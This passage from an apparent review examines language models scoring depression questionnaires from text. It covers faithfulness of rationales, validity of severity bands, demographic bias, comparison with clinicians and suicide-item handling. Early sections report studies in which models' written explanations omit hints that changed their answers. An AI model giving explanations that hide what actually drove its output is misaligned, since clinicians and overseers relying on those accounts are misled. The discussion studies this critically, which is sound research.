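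The model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, answered that the patient was at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when Ahsan and colleagues made the patient female. The difference between Black and white patients was 8.25 points, although it varied widely between prompts. The few sample outputs contain reasons other than gender or race, such as an eviction, alcohol withdrawal or an interest in alternative medicine, but Ahsan and colleagues did not count how often the model gave gender or race as a reason.

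That count matters because a faithfulness test must check both whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions what changed it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit that adds demographic details to clinical questions, distinguishes the two and does not present its results as a measure of faithfulness.

Adding a hint to a prompt makes it easy to check whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), one of the first studies of the problem, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

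Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. A fixed answer position now had almost no effect, but an explicit wrong hint had a large one. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without hints, but chose the wrong option in 74% to 85% of cases when a hint marked it as correct. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude did so about half the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their rates may differ.

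In questionnaire scoring, a referral note that calls a patient severely depressed could act as a hint. The system's instructions can too. For example, Wang and colleagues instructed their system to prefer minor diagnoses, and none of the three printed explanations mentions this. If the instruction lowered a score, an explanation that cites only the posts leaves out one cause of that score.

### Scoring with and without written reasoning

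A rationale can influence the score only if the model writes it before the score. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the model gives the same answer after most of the reasoning is cut, it probably didn't need the part that was cut.

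Afolabi and colleagues redacted one reasoning step at a time, and only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. This figure may understate the importance of the reasoning, because two steps can support the same answer, so that removing either one alone doesn't change it. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, yet they concluded that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They based this on comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, which doesn't show which change was more common, because far fewer answers were wrong to begin with.

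Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the part of a hint's influence that passes through the written reasoning from the rest. In several tests, including some with Llama 3.3 70B, part of the influence passed through reasoning that didn't mention the hint.

For depression scores, researchers have mostly compared accuracy with and without the model reasoning first. Small models that reasoned first had weaker results, which Ravenda and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to manage several steps. On the 2019 eRisk data, Claude's exact agreement rose from 32.4% when it answered directly to 38.3% or 41.9% when it reasoned first, but its category agreement fell from 50% to 45% or 35%. The encoders also differed, so the reasoning may not explain the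 whole change.

Reasoning helped more in *Dep-LLM* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses depression from interviews. Removing the thinking steps lowered the system's result on one performance measure from 0.849 to 0.711. Findings like these show that asking for reasoning can change a model's answers, but not that the reasoning accurately explains any one of them.

Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested a design in which the model marks which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms a Reddit post shows and copies out a quotation for each. A program then counts the marked symptoms and turns the count into a severity label. The reader therefore knows how the marked symptoms led to the label, but not why the model marked them.

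Chen compared this design with asking for a label directly and with asking for free reasoning followed by a label. The table shows results for 706 posts from DepSign, a collection of posts from mental-health forums. Experts had labelled 50 posts severe. Each cell gives the agreement with the experts' labels (weighted kappa), then the number of severe posts missed. The counting rule was set without using any of the labels.

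| Model | Direct label | Reasoning first | Counting symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.162; 13 missed | 0.112; 10 missed | 0.255; 47 missed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.109; 9 missed | 0.228; 16 missed | 0.207; 42 missed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.151; 17 missed | 0.220; 19 missed | 0.207; 42 missed |

Reasoning before scoring improved agreement for the two larger models, mainly because it made them less likely to rate posts too high. Counting symptoms gave them about the same agreement as reasoning but missed most of the severe posts. A single post seldom mentions the five symptoms that the rule required for a severe label.

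A further experiment by Chen gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. The models wrote a line on each of the nine symptoms and then chose a label. Their own labels missed 13 to 19 of the severe posts, but labels calculated from the same lines missed 37 to 44, so the models must have used something other than the number of symptoms they had listed. They may have responded to how intense the wording was, which would be reasonable, or to the general tone of the post.

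Counting was much more repeatable than free reasoning. When Chen ran the two larger models again on another collection of 706 posts, 105 and 132 labels changed with free reasoning, compared with 21 and 29 with counting. The larger models' quotations matched the posts word for word at least 97.7% of the time. This is evidence of grounding, though Chen calls it faithful extraction, because a model can copy a sentence accurately without having relied on it to choose the label.

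### Looking for symptoms inside the model

Researchers could also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If they could find the activations that represent fatigue, they could check, without relying on the rationale, whether those activations affect the fatigue score.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues looked for such representations in Gemma-3-27B (*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Two psychiatrists sorted 51 symptom descriptions, taken from diagnostic manuals, rating scales and similar sources, into mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. The three groups were most distinct at layer 21 of the model's 62. Averaging the activations for each group at that layer gave one "symptom vector" per group.

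They then measured how strongly 423 new passages from a memoir, a handbook and Reddit pointed along each vector. The table shows the medians.

| Passages about | Mood vector | Bodily vector | Suicidality vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the matching group has the highest value, so the activations contain information about the kind of symptom. But in each row, the highest value is for suicidality, even when the passages are about mood or bodily symptoms. The three numbers for a single passage therefore don't directly give its symptom profile.

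A separate vector for depression in general ranked a depressive passage above a description of a happy moment 78.9% of the time. Two of the happy descriptions scored clearly too high, and one of them was about a sore throat clearing up.

Zhu and colleagues studied one model and only three broad groups of symptoms. They had another language model rewrite all the texts in the third person, which may have affected the results. They also removed severity ratings from the descriptions, so the vectors can't show how the model distinguishes a score of 1 from a score of 2. They caution that agreement with clinicians' labels is not clinical validation.

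The study's biggest limitation for judging faithfulness is that the model didn't score anyone. The study shows that symptom information is present in the activations, but not that a model uses it when filling in a questionnaire. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) has the same limitation. It describes a separate program trained to predict people's PHQ-9 answers from a model's activations, and that program could rely on patterns that the model doesn't use when it fills in the questionnaire itself.

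Ahsan and colleagues' patching experiment goes further because changing the activations changed the answers. In a comparable test for questionnaires, researchers would suppress a model's representation of fatigue, check whether the fatigue score fell more than the other scores, and compare the result with the rationale. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports finding no clinical study that measured how much a model's internal reasoning differs from what it writes.

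### Rationales as pointers to evidence

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful. If it leads a reader to the post about giving up football and choir, the reader can check that the user wrote it, consider what it shows about fatigue and choose a score. The reader can do this without knowing why the model chose 2, so the rationale only has to be grounded in the user's text, which is easier to check than faithfulness.

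This works only if readers open the posts and form their own view. Even then, the rationale directs them to evidence for the score the model has already chosen. If the user wrote a week later that they had rejoined the choir, a rationale for a 2 might leave that out. A system could reduce this problem by also showing the strongest evidence for a higher score and for a lower one.

Someone deciding whether to use the system with a new group of people needs to know whether the scores depend on gender, on how much a person posts or on a remark in a referral note. Reading more rationales may never reveal this, so they would have to change those details and score the texts again.

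## What the score measures and for whom

A score can be repeatable, close to the person's own answers and backed by real quotations, and still not mean what a reader thinks it means. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidance on tests, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Three organisations, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have published the *Standards* together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

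By this definition, the validity of the BDI-II depends on how its scores are interpreted. A total of 24 could be taken to mean "this person reports moderate symptoms" or "this person has major depression", and the second interpretation needs more evidence. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats an interpretation as an argument in which every step needs support. When a model fills in the BDI-II, the argument might be that a post about giving up football justifies a 2 for fatigue, that the 21 item scores add up to 24, that 24 falls in the moderate band, and that a score in that band indicates a depressive disorder.

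### From text to item scores

Inferring item scores from text fails when people who write much the same thing would answer the questionnaire differently. Stallman and Haeffel (2025), in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, found clear examples in data from 930 undergraduates. The students imagined 12 bad events, such as a low exam grade, and wrote down a cause for each. They also rated how lasting and far-reaching each cause was and what the event would mean for their future and self-worth. The average rating, from 1 to 7, measures a style of thinking that makes depression more likely.

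One student who wrote "Not outgoing enough" and "Didn't work hard enough" scored 5.04, while another who wrote "I'm not being outgoing enough" and "I didn't work hard enough on it" scored 2.46. When GPT models rated the written causes under 23 prompts, only two prompts gave scores that predicted changes in depressive symptoms in both runs. In a separate sample, neither prompt's scores predicted these changes, but the students' own ratings still did.

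The study used older models and short answers, and it measured a style of thinking. A post that describes a symptom is more direct evidence of that symptom. But the BDI-II also requires judgements of degree, such as how much more tired someone is than usual, and two people whose answers would differ can complain of tiredness in the same words.

Some studies report high scores for this step but measure them against a weak standard. Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health*, report an F1 of 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini at finding PHQ-9 symptoms in posts. The reference labels came from GPT-4o, and clinicians kept only the ones they agreed with. This removed the posts that GPT-4o had labelled wrongly, which are probably the harder ones. The comparison also didn't include PHQ-9 answers from the people who wrote the posts.

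### From item scores to a total and a severity band

Adding up item scores makes sense if each item adds some separate information about the same condition. When people fill in the BDI-II themselves, researchers can check this by studying how their answers vary together. A model's scores can vary together because of the model's general impression of the person or the wording of the form. Lin cites a preprint on the DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC interviews that found that the pattern among symptoms in models' scores was closer to the questionnaire's wording than to people's self-reports. A model with this fault might give similar scores for tiredness and loss of energy because the two items sound alike.

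The total also depends on how the system produces it. For eight of the 11 models in Lin's tests with numerical answers, the total was higher when a program added up the model's symptom scores than when the model estimated the total directly. Both methods separated people above and below the cut-off equally well, with a median AUC of 0.78. The same total from the same model can therefore indicate different severity, depending on the method used.

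This matters for severity bands because they depend on the exact number of points. Suppose a model's total is 8 points plus half the person's own total. It would give 13 to someone whose own total is 10 and 28 to someone whose own total is 40. The correlation would be 1, but under the manual's bands the model would rate people as severe only if their own total was at least 42. Real systems have compressed scores in a similar way, including those tested on chatbot conversations and recorded interviews.

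Working out new bands for the model's totals can correct a consistent distortion, but not disagreement about who is more depressed than whom. When Lin made every set-up flag the same number of people, pairs of reasonably accurate set-ups still disagreed on 18% of participants. About 30% of the people flagged by one set-up were not flagged by the other.

### From a severity band to a clinical condition

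Another illness can produce a high BDI-II total even when the person fills in the form, and using a model may add further confusion between illnesses. Lin compared the models' depression scores with participants' answers to a PTSD questionnaire. The scores correlated significantly more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with the PTSD one in only 4% of the 880 set-ups.

Scores on the depression and PTSD questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so the study can't show whether the models could distinguish the two conditions in people who have only one. But among participants below the depression cut-off, the models flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their depression scores predicted. They were also more likely to flag people who talked more. The models may have detected depression that the questionnaire missed, or responded to general distress and the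 amount of speech.

### Whether the questionnaire's validity carries over

The main difficulty with a machine-filled BDI-II is that the research behind the form concerns people answering questions about themselves. They can draw on two weeks of private experience, including things they have never told anyone, while a model guesses their answers from what they happened to write.

The difference in process would matter less if the model reproduced everyone's answers exactly. The two sets of scores would then have the same relationship to diagnoses, at least in that group of people. With imperfect agreement, knowing how the model relates to the questionnaire and how the questionnaire relates to clinicians' ratings isn't enough. If those two correlations are r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the model and the clinicians can lie anywhere in the range

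r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If a model's totals correlate at 0.70 with people's own totals, and people's own totals correlate at 0.75 with clinicians' ratings, the model's correlation with clinicians' ratings could be anything from 0.05 to almost 1. It would be about 0.53 if the model's errors were unrelated to what clinicians notice beyond the questionnaire. The model's totals could also match clinicians' ratings better than people's own totals do, for example if people's text reveals symptoms that they play down on the form. Only a direct comparison with clinicians' ratings can show how closely the model matches them.

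Some of the evidence for the BDI-II still applies when a model fills it in, because the items cover the main symptoms of depression whoever scores them. But its reliability, severity bands and accuracy against diagnoses were established using scores that people produced, so researchers have to establish them again for a model.

### The case for using questionnaires anyway

Ravenda and colleagues argue that questionnaires help a model even when there is no training data. Deciding whether someone is depressed requires one broad judgement from many posts, and a questionnaire divides that judgement into smaller questions that clinicians already use. On this view, the questions have to be good, but the model doesn't have to imitate how people answer them. The total score can be judged by how well it identifies people with depression.

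The test used eRisk's 2017 data, which cover 52 Reddit users labelled as depressed and 349 controls. GPT-4o-mini either answered directly whether each user was depressed or filled in a questionnaire. In the second case, the system flagged anyone who reached the questionnaire's cut-off for moderate depression, which was 20 on the BDI-II, 10 on the PHQ-9 and 14 on the depression part of the Depression Anxiety Stress Scales (DASS-42).

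In the table, precision is the share of flagged users who were in the depressed group, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Controls flagged | Correct flags if 5% of people are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 23% | 14% |
| DASS-42 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 17% | 17% |
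| BDI-II | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 16% | 20% |
| PHQ-9 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3% | 44% |
| All three combined | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 9% | 28% |

Using the BDI-II identified about as many depressed users as the direct question did, with about 27 fewer false alarms among 349 controls, a difference unlikely to be chance. With questionnaires for anorexia and problem gambling, the same approach also had a higher F1 than the best eRisk entries for detecting those conditions. These results are good evidence that working through a questionnaire can help a model.

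These results are weaker evidence that the help comes from the questionnaires' clinical validation. The DASS-42, also an established questionnaire, hardly improved on the direct question. A home-made list of symptoms might have worked as well as the BDI-II, but Ravenda and colleagues didn't try one. The direct question also produced only a yes or no, so they couldn't adjust how readily it flagged people. A fairer test would have the model rate the likelihood of depression from 0 to 100, then compare the methods at the same number of false alarms.

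The test also gives reason to doubt that the cut-offs kept their meaning. Scores of 10 on the PHQ-9 and 20 on the BDI-II are both supposed to mark moderate depression. But the published figures imply that the model flagged about 34 of the 401 people with the PHQ-9 and about 95 of the same people with the BDI-II. Some of this gap may come from the search for posts, which used the answer options for the BDI-II but only the questions for the PHQ-9. Ravenda and colleagues caution that the cut-offs may need adapting for social media.

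### How many flagged people would be depressed

Precision depends on how common depression is in the group, so the figures from the 2017 test would not hold in the general population. With the BDI-II, the model had a recall of 0.76, so it flagged about 40 of the 52 depressed users. At a precision of 42%, it flagged about 95 people in total, including about 55 of the 349 controls, a false alarm rate of about 16%.

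In the test data, 13% of users were in the depressed group. A realistic figure for screening the public is nearer 5%, since Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026), in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, put the share of adults with depression worldwide at about 5.7%. If p is the share of people who are depressed, R is the recall and F is the share of other people flagged by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is

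pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

If 50 of 1,000 people were depressed, the system would flag 38 of those 50 and about 150 of the other 950, so only about one in five flagged people would be depressed. With the PHQ-9 version, about 44% of flagged people would be depressed, but it would miss more than half of those with depression.

Using the BDI-II, the model detected 76% of cases and correctly left 84% of controls unflagged. In the pooled studies of people who filled in the form themselves, the figures were 86% and 78%. The results are close but not directly comparable, because the pooled studies compared the form with a diagnosis, while the 2017 data use a much looser standard.

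### Declared diagnoses and Reddit volunteers

The users in the 2017 depressed group had written on Reddit that they had a diagnosis. Other studies found participants the same way. *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* describes a study that searched for tweets such as "I was diagnosed with depression today". For *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* (2019), Leis, Ronzano and colleagues collected the timelines of 90 users who had explicitly mentioned their depression.

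Using self-declared diagnoses makes it easy to find many people with depression, but it selects those who have seen a professional, or say they have, and are willing to write about it. They probably discuss their symptoms more openly than other people with depression, which would make a system's recall look too high. Ravenda and colleagues removed "depression" and related words from the posts in which users declared their diagnosis, but mentions of therapy or medication could still reveal it. Some users may also have recovered since they were diagnosed.

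The control group, by contrast, may include people with depression who never mentioned a diagnosis. If 5% of the 349 controls were depressed, up to 17 of the 55 apparent false alarms would be correct. The estimate of one correct flag in five could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because the depressed group was unusually open.

These labelling errors may affect some groups more than others. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) cites evidence that Black and Hispanic people in the United States are less likely than white people to be treated for depression. If they are also less likely to be diagnosed, researchers who rely on declared diagnoses will more often put depressed members of these groups in the control group by mistake. A model trained on such data could learn to miss depression in Black and Hispanic people.

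The eRisk volunteers of 2019 to 2021 filled in the BDI-II themselves, so their data don't depend on a declared diagnosis. But good agreement with their answers wouldn't show that a system works for people who post rarely, use another platform or write in another language.

### When the same score means different things

Comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with equally severe depression have the same chance of each item score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, if Xᵢ is the score on item i, θ is the person's true severity and g is the group, then

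P(Xᵢ | θ, g) = P(Xᵢ | θ).

*Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, describes this as necessary for valid comparisons between populations. It shows that a personality test fails this condition when used to compare language models with people. A similar check could compare people's own BDI-II answers with those a model gives for them.

A common way to test invariance is to model each item score as

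Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ,

where τᵢ is the item's starting level, λᵢ is how strongly it rises with severity and εᵢ is error. Suppose one group writes less openly about its feelings, and this lowers τᵢ by 0.3 points on all 21 items. A model's totals for that group would be about 6 points too low. Someone who should get 24 would get about 18, which is mild instead of moderate in the manual's bands.

A difference between two groups' average scores doesn't prove that the scores are biased, because one group may really be more depressed. To check for bias, researchers have to compare people with the same severity on another measure, ideally a clinical interview, since groups can also differ in how they answer questionnaires.

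### Race and gender

Some of the clearest evidence of a group difference comes from *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024), which compared Facebook users' language with their self-reported depression. Frequent use of "I", a well-known sign of depression, was associated with depression in white users but not in Black users. Models that could predict depression from white users' posts performed poorly on Black users' posts.

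De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may reflect how people use Facebook more than how Black people express depression. Public posts contain little context, and people who expect prejudice may discuss their mental health only in private. Rai and colleagues also used BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, while newer models are trained on far more everyday writing. These are good reasons not to generalise the result to therapy sessions or private chats. But if people hold back in public, a newer model given the same public posts would still lack the evidence.

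Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested GPT-4o-mini and a smaller trained model, Mental-RoBERTa, on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini detected depression in 81% of the women who had it and 74% of the men who had it. This 7-point gap was half the size of Mental-RoBERTa's, and Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini had less gender bias.

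Their other figures, however, show that GPT-4o-mini was less accurate for men than for women. Balanced accuracy averages the share of depressed people detected and the share of other people correctly left unflagged. For GPT-4o-mini it was 0.79 for women and 0.69 for men, a wider gap than Mental-RoBERTa's 0.72 and 0.66. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 36% of the men without depression and 23% of the women without it. Their fairness measure doesn't reflect this difference because it compares only detection rates.

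Racial differences persisted with GPT-4o-mini, and neither extra examples nor an instruction to treat everyone equally effectively reduced them. But only nine African American and three Hispanic participants had depression. A single missed case lowers the Hispanic detection rate by 33 percentage points, so the sample is too small for a useful estimate for that group.

The choice of model can also change the conclusions of research on groups. In Lin's data, women reported slightly more severe depression than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 880 set-ups, 16% reversed the direction of this difference, and 14% produced a significant difference.

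### Language, culture and platform

Signs of depression also vary between languages. The survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) calls this a key challenge and describes researchers who built separate models for Chinese and English. Junias and colleagues cite work in which models detected depression more accurately in English, probably because more of their training data was in English. They also list differences in vocabulary, grammar and turn-taking as possible causes of unequal results. These can also vary between dialects and cultures that share a language.

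Even within one group, the signs of depression in language depend on what people are writing about. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* reports that young adults' symptoms were linked to their language when they described bad memories, but not good ones. The same person's posts on a support forum and a hobby forum could therefore give different impressions.

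How much someone posts is an unreliable sign of depression. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* (2018) cites research in which people with depression posted more often than others, but *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* describes a study in which social activity fell before depression began.

Wang, Marchese and colleagues found that the online behavior associated with depression symptoms also differs between phones and desktop computers. They recorded the web and app use of 1,146 German adults for six months and had them fill in the PHQ-9 every month. On phones, people with persistent moderate to severe symptoms spent more time on social media than those with minimal symptoms (0.57 hours a day against 0.42), and more of their activity took place at night. On desktop computers, people with more severe bodily symptoms, such as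 fatigue and poor sleep, spent less time on news and shopping.

The study is indirect evidence about questionnaire scoring, because it did not examine what people wrote and their behaviour explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptoms. But if people with more severe symptoms use social media more on their phones, late at night, the posts a system retrieves may over-represent the hours when they feel worst. A system trained on daytime forum posts could then score the same person differently on another platform, even if their BDI-II answers had not changed.

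## Using the score in place of a clinician's assessment

Even an accurate severity score gives a clinician only part of the information needed to decide on treatment. The clinician also needs to know what is causing the symptoms, how long they have lasted, how much they disrupt the person's life and whether the person is in danger.

### What a clinician finds out by asking

The clinician version of the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, usually takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*. It covers bipolar, psychotic, anxiety and substance-related disorders as well as depression, so much of the time is spent on conditions the BDI-II has no items for.

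Suppose a man named Daniel has spent a month posting that he can't get out of bed, avoids his friends and sees no point in anything. A model reads his posts and estimates his BDI-II total at 31, which is in the severe range. Daniel then fills in the form himself and scores 30, so the model has predicted his total very well.

But eleven months earlier he wrote: "Three hours' sleep and I feel amazing. Just signed the lease on a second shop." An interviewer would ask whether he had ever had several days of unusual energy with little need for sleep, and what he did during them. His answers might point to bipolar disorder, which would change the treatment. An antidepressant taken on its own can trigger mania in some people with the condition.

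The BDI-II has no item on mania, so a system that searches for its 21 items isn't set up to look for mania. The system might even retrieve the post about three hours' sleep for the sleep item and add points to the depression score.

Physical illness can mislead in the same way. An underactive thyroid can cause tiredness, poor concentration and low mood, and a blood test is needed to confirm it. Medication, alcohol and other drugs can also produce depressive symptoms. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot for depression, they wanted a clinician to check for such causes before prescribing the chatbot (FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025)).

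Telling depression from normal grief also requires judgement. DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American diagnostic manual, removed an earlier rule that excluded many recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression. ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, has a long section on the distinction. It also bases severity on how intense the symptoms are and how much they impair functioning, according to *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*. Two people with a BDI-II total of 24 may differ greatly in impairment if one still goes to work and the other has stopped washing.

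When someone says they are exhausted, an interviewer can ask when it began and whether they have been working nights, and can notice slowed speech or a smell of alcohol. A language model that scores the person's text afterwards can't ask these questions or observe the person.

Most of these gaps come from the questionnaire, though, and a paper BDI-II would have misled Daniel's doctor just as badly. A system designed to look for mania could find his old post. Daniel might not think to mention it while depressed, and a doctor with ten minutes might never ask about past mania.

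### How far clinicians agree, and how often they miss depression

Clinicians also often disagree with each other when they diagnose depression. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients in their usual way. For major depression in adults, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. It was 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.67 for PTSD.

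On average, about 30% of patients at those four sites had major depression, so when one clinician diagnosed it, the chance that the other did too was about 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or 50%. Clinicians probably disagreed partly because many patients had several disorders. One clinician might record both PTSD and depression where another attributed all the symptoms to PTSD.

More structured interviews give more consistent results. When people took a standardised, computer-assisted interview twice, kappa for lifetime major depression was 0.77 (*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*). In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater who watched recordings of SCID interviews agreed with the first at 0.84. But both raters judged the same questions and answers, so that figure doesn't account for differences in what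 interviewers ask or what patients tell them.

Doctors can also agree well on a simple written case. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose fictional patients. Agreement across all nine cases was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48), but 88% of the doctors who read the depression case chose a depressive disorder. This is only one clear-cut case, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in the field trials arose from the interviews and from patients with several disorders. A model that scores a finished transcript avoids the problems of interviewing only because someone else has done the interview.

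General practitioners (GPs), who provide most care for depression, often miss it. *Clinical diagnosis of depression in primary care* (2009), a meta-analysis, found that their unaided diagnoses had a sensitivity of 50.1% and a specificity of 81.3%. Out of 100 patients, a GP would identify about 10 with depression, miss another 10 and diagnose it in 15 who don't have it. Accuracy improved when GPs assessed patients over three to 12 months instead of once.

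Detection seems to be much worse in poorer countries. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings* reviewed 12 reports from low- and middle-income countries. In four of them clinicians detected no cases, and in another five they detected fewer than 12%. The review's pooled detection rate of 3.9% should be read with caution, because it comes from two reports that counted everyone who scored 5 or more on the PHQ-9 as depressed. That cut-off includes people with mild symptoms, many of whom would not meet criteria for a depressive disorder.

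### What a second reading could add

These figures are the best argument for automated scoring, because a system can be useful to people who would otherwise get a short appointment or none at all, even if it falls short of an ideal 90-minute interview.

Among 1,000 primary care patients, 219 would have depression at the rate used in the meta-analysis. GPs would miss about 109 of them and correctly rule out depression in about 635 others. If a model then read something written by each of these 744 or so patients, with the 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity of Ravenda and colleagues' BDI-II test on Reddit users, it would flag about 83 of the missed cases and about 102 people without depression. Interviewing all 185 with the SCID would take roughly 140 to 280 hours.

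Some clinics would think this worthwhile, but the estimate is optimistic. It assumes that the Reddit figures apply to patients and that the model's errors are unrelated to the GP's, but patients who say little about their mood to a doctor may also write little about it. The clinic could instead hand out the PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes, so the model is useful only if it does something the form doesn't, such as reaching people who won't fill it in.

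### The evidence each use needs

In research on groups, nobody's treatment depends on a single score, and random errors partly cancel out, but they still weaken the relationships researchers are looking for. Suppose unemployment correlates at 0.30 with people's own BDI-II totals, and a model's totals correlate at 0.70 with people's own. If the model's errors are unrelated to unemployment, the correlation between unemployment and the model's totals will be about 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and detecting it will take about twice as many people.

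A larger sample can't correct errors that are related to unemployment. If unemployed people post more and the model scores frequent posters higher, the study will find a difference in depression even where none exists. To measure and correct the model's bias, researchers need questionnaires filled in by a sample of people from each group they compare.

Before using the score for screening, a clinic needs evidence from the people it will screen. Everyone in the study, or a random sample that includes people the model did not flag, should have a diagnostic interview, because otherwise there is no way to count the cases the model missed. Jin and colleagues describe a positive result on their chat version of the Beck short form as a flag for further clinical assessment, which is the right way to treat it. The clinic also needs enough staff to do those assessments. Finding more cases is of little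 use if those people only join a waiting list, so a trial should then test whether more people get suitable treatment and recover.

Monitoring a patient in care is less risky in some ways. A clinician has already considered bipolar disorder and physical illness, knows the patient and can respond to a change. The evidence has to show that the score tracks changes within one person, including relapses, and that the clinician learns of them before the next appointment. The evidence also has to come from an unchanged system, because a new model can shift the score by several points. A patient who stops writing may be busy, bored with the app or very ill, so the system should report that text is missing rather than carry the last score forward.

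Using the score instead of a clinician's interview requires the strongest evidence. Researchers would have to include consecutive patients with severe depression, bipolar disorder, psychosis, substance use and physical illness, not only the clear cases. The FDA's advisers said that trials may need to show that a device working alone performs as well as one with human involvement. They also wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials. They were more comfortable with a device working alone to treat mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression.

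Such a study needs a more reliable standard than one ordinary interview, preferably one that combines structured interviews, medical tests and several months of follow-up. Suppose two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate and agree with each other at a kappa of 0.28. Even a system that was always right would then agree with either of them at a kappa of at most √0.28, or about 0.53. A system that agreed with one clinician more closely than that might have learned that clinician's mistakes.

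None of the questionnaire-scoring studies described so far meets these requirements for replacing an interview. The evidence is strongest for using the scores in research on groups, provided that researchers check them locally. Some systems are also accurate enough to justify trials in screening and monitoring.

### The suicidal thoughts item

A total score can obscure the most important answer, which is the one about suicidal thoughts. Someone with a BDI-II total of 9 is in the minimal band, even if 2 of those points come from choosing "I would like to kill myself" on that item. A system therefore has to report the item separately, and a clinic has to decide beforehand how to respond to a positive answer.

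Errors on this item also differ in the harm they do. A false alarm can frighten or embarrass someone, use up staff time and, at worst, lead to a police visit, while a missed case can end in a death that someone might have prevented. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 people have suicidal thoughts, and a system detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 24 people, wrongly flag about 49, and miss six. Lowering the threshold would find some of those six but wrongly flag more people.

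The six are worse off than people nobody has assessed if a clinician reads their 0 as a denial. When a patient answers no in an interview, the clinician can rephrase the question, notice hesitation and speak to relatives. A system that finds no relevant post should therefore leave the item unscored, so that a clinician knows to ask.

A positive answer raises another problem if nobody asked the person the question. Jin and colleagues' participants had come to a psychological service, agreed to take part and had a research assistant nearby. If a participant's replies suggested suicidal thoughts, the assistant immediately told the psychiatrist on duty, who assessed the participant in person.

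Someone who scores Reddit histories has none of these arrangements. The author of a post may be anonymous and live in another country, and the post may be two years old. Before scoring any posts, the operator should decide who will read the alerts, how quickly, and how they will reach the person. If nobody can do this, the operator should not score individuals for suicidal thoughts. Even if the operator leaves that item out, staff may still come across an alarming post while checking a rationale for another item.

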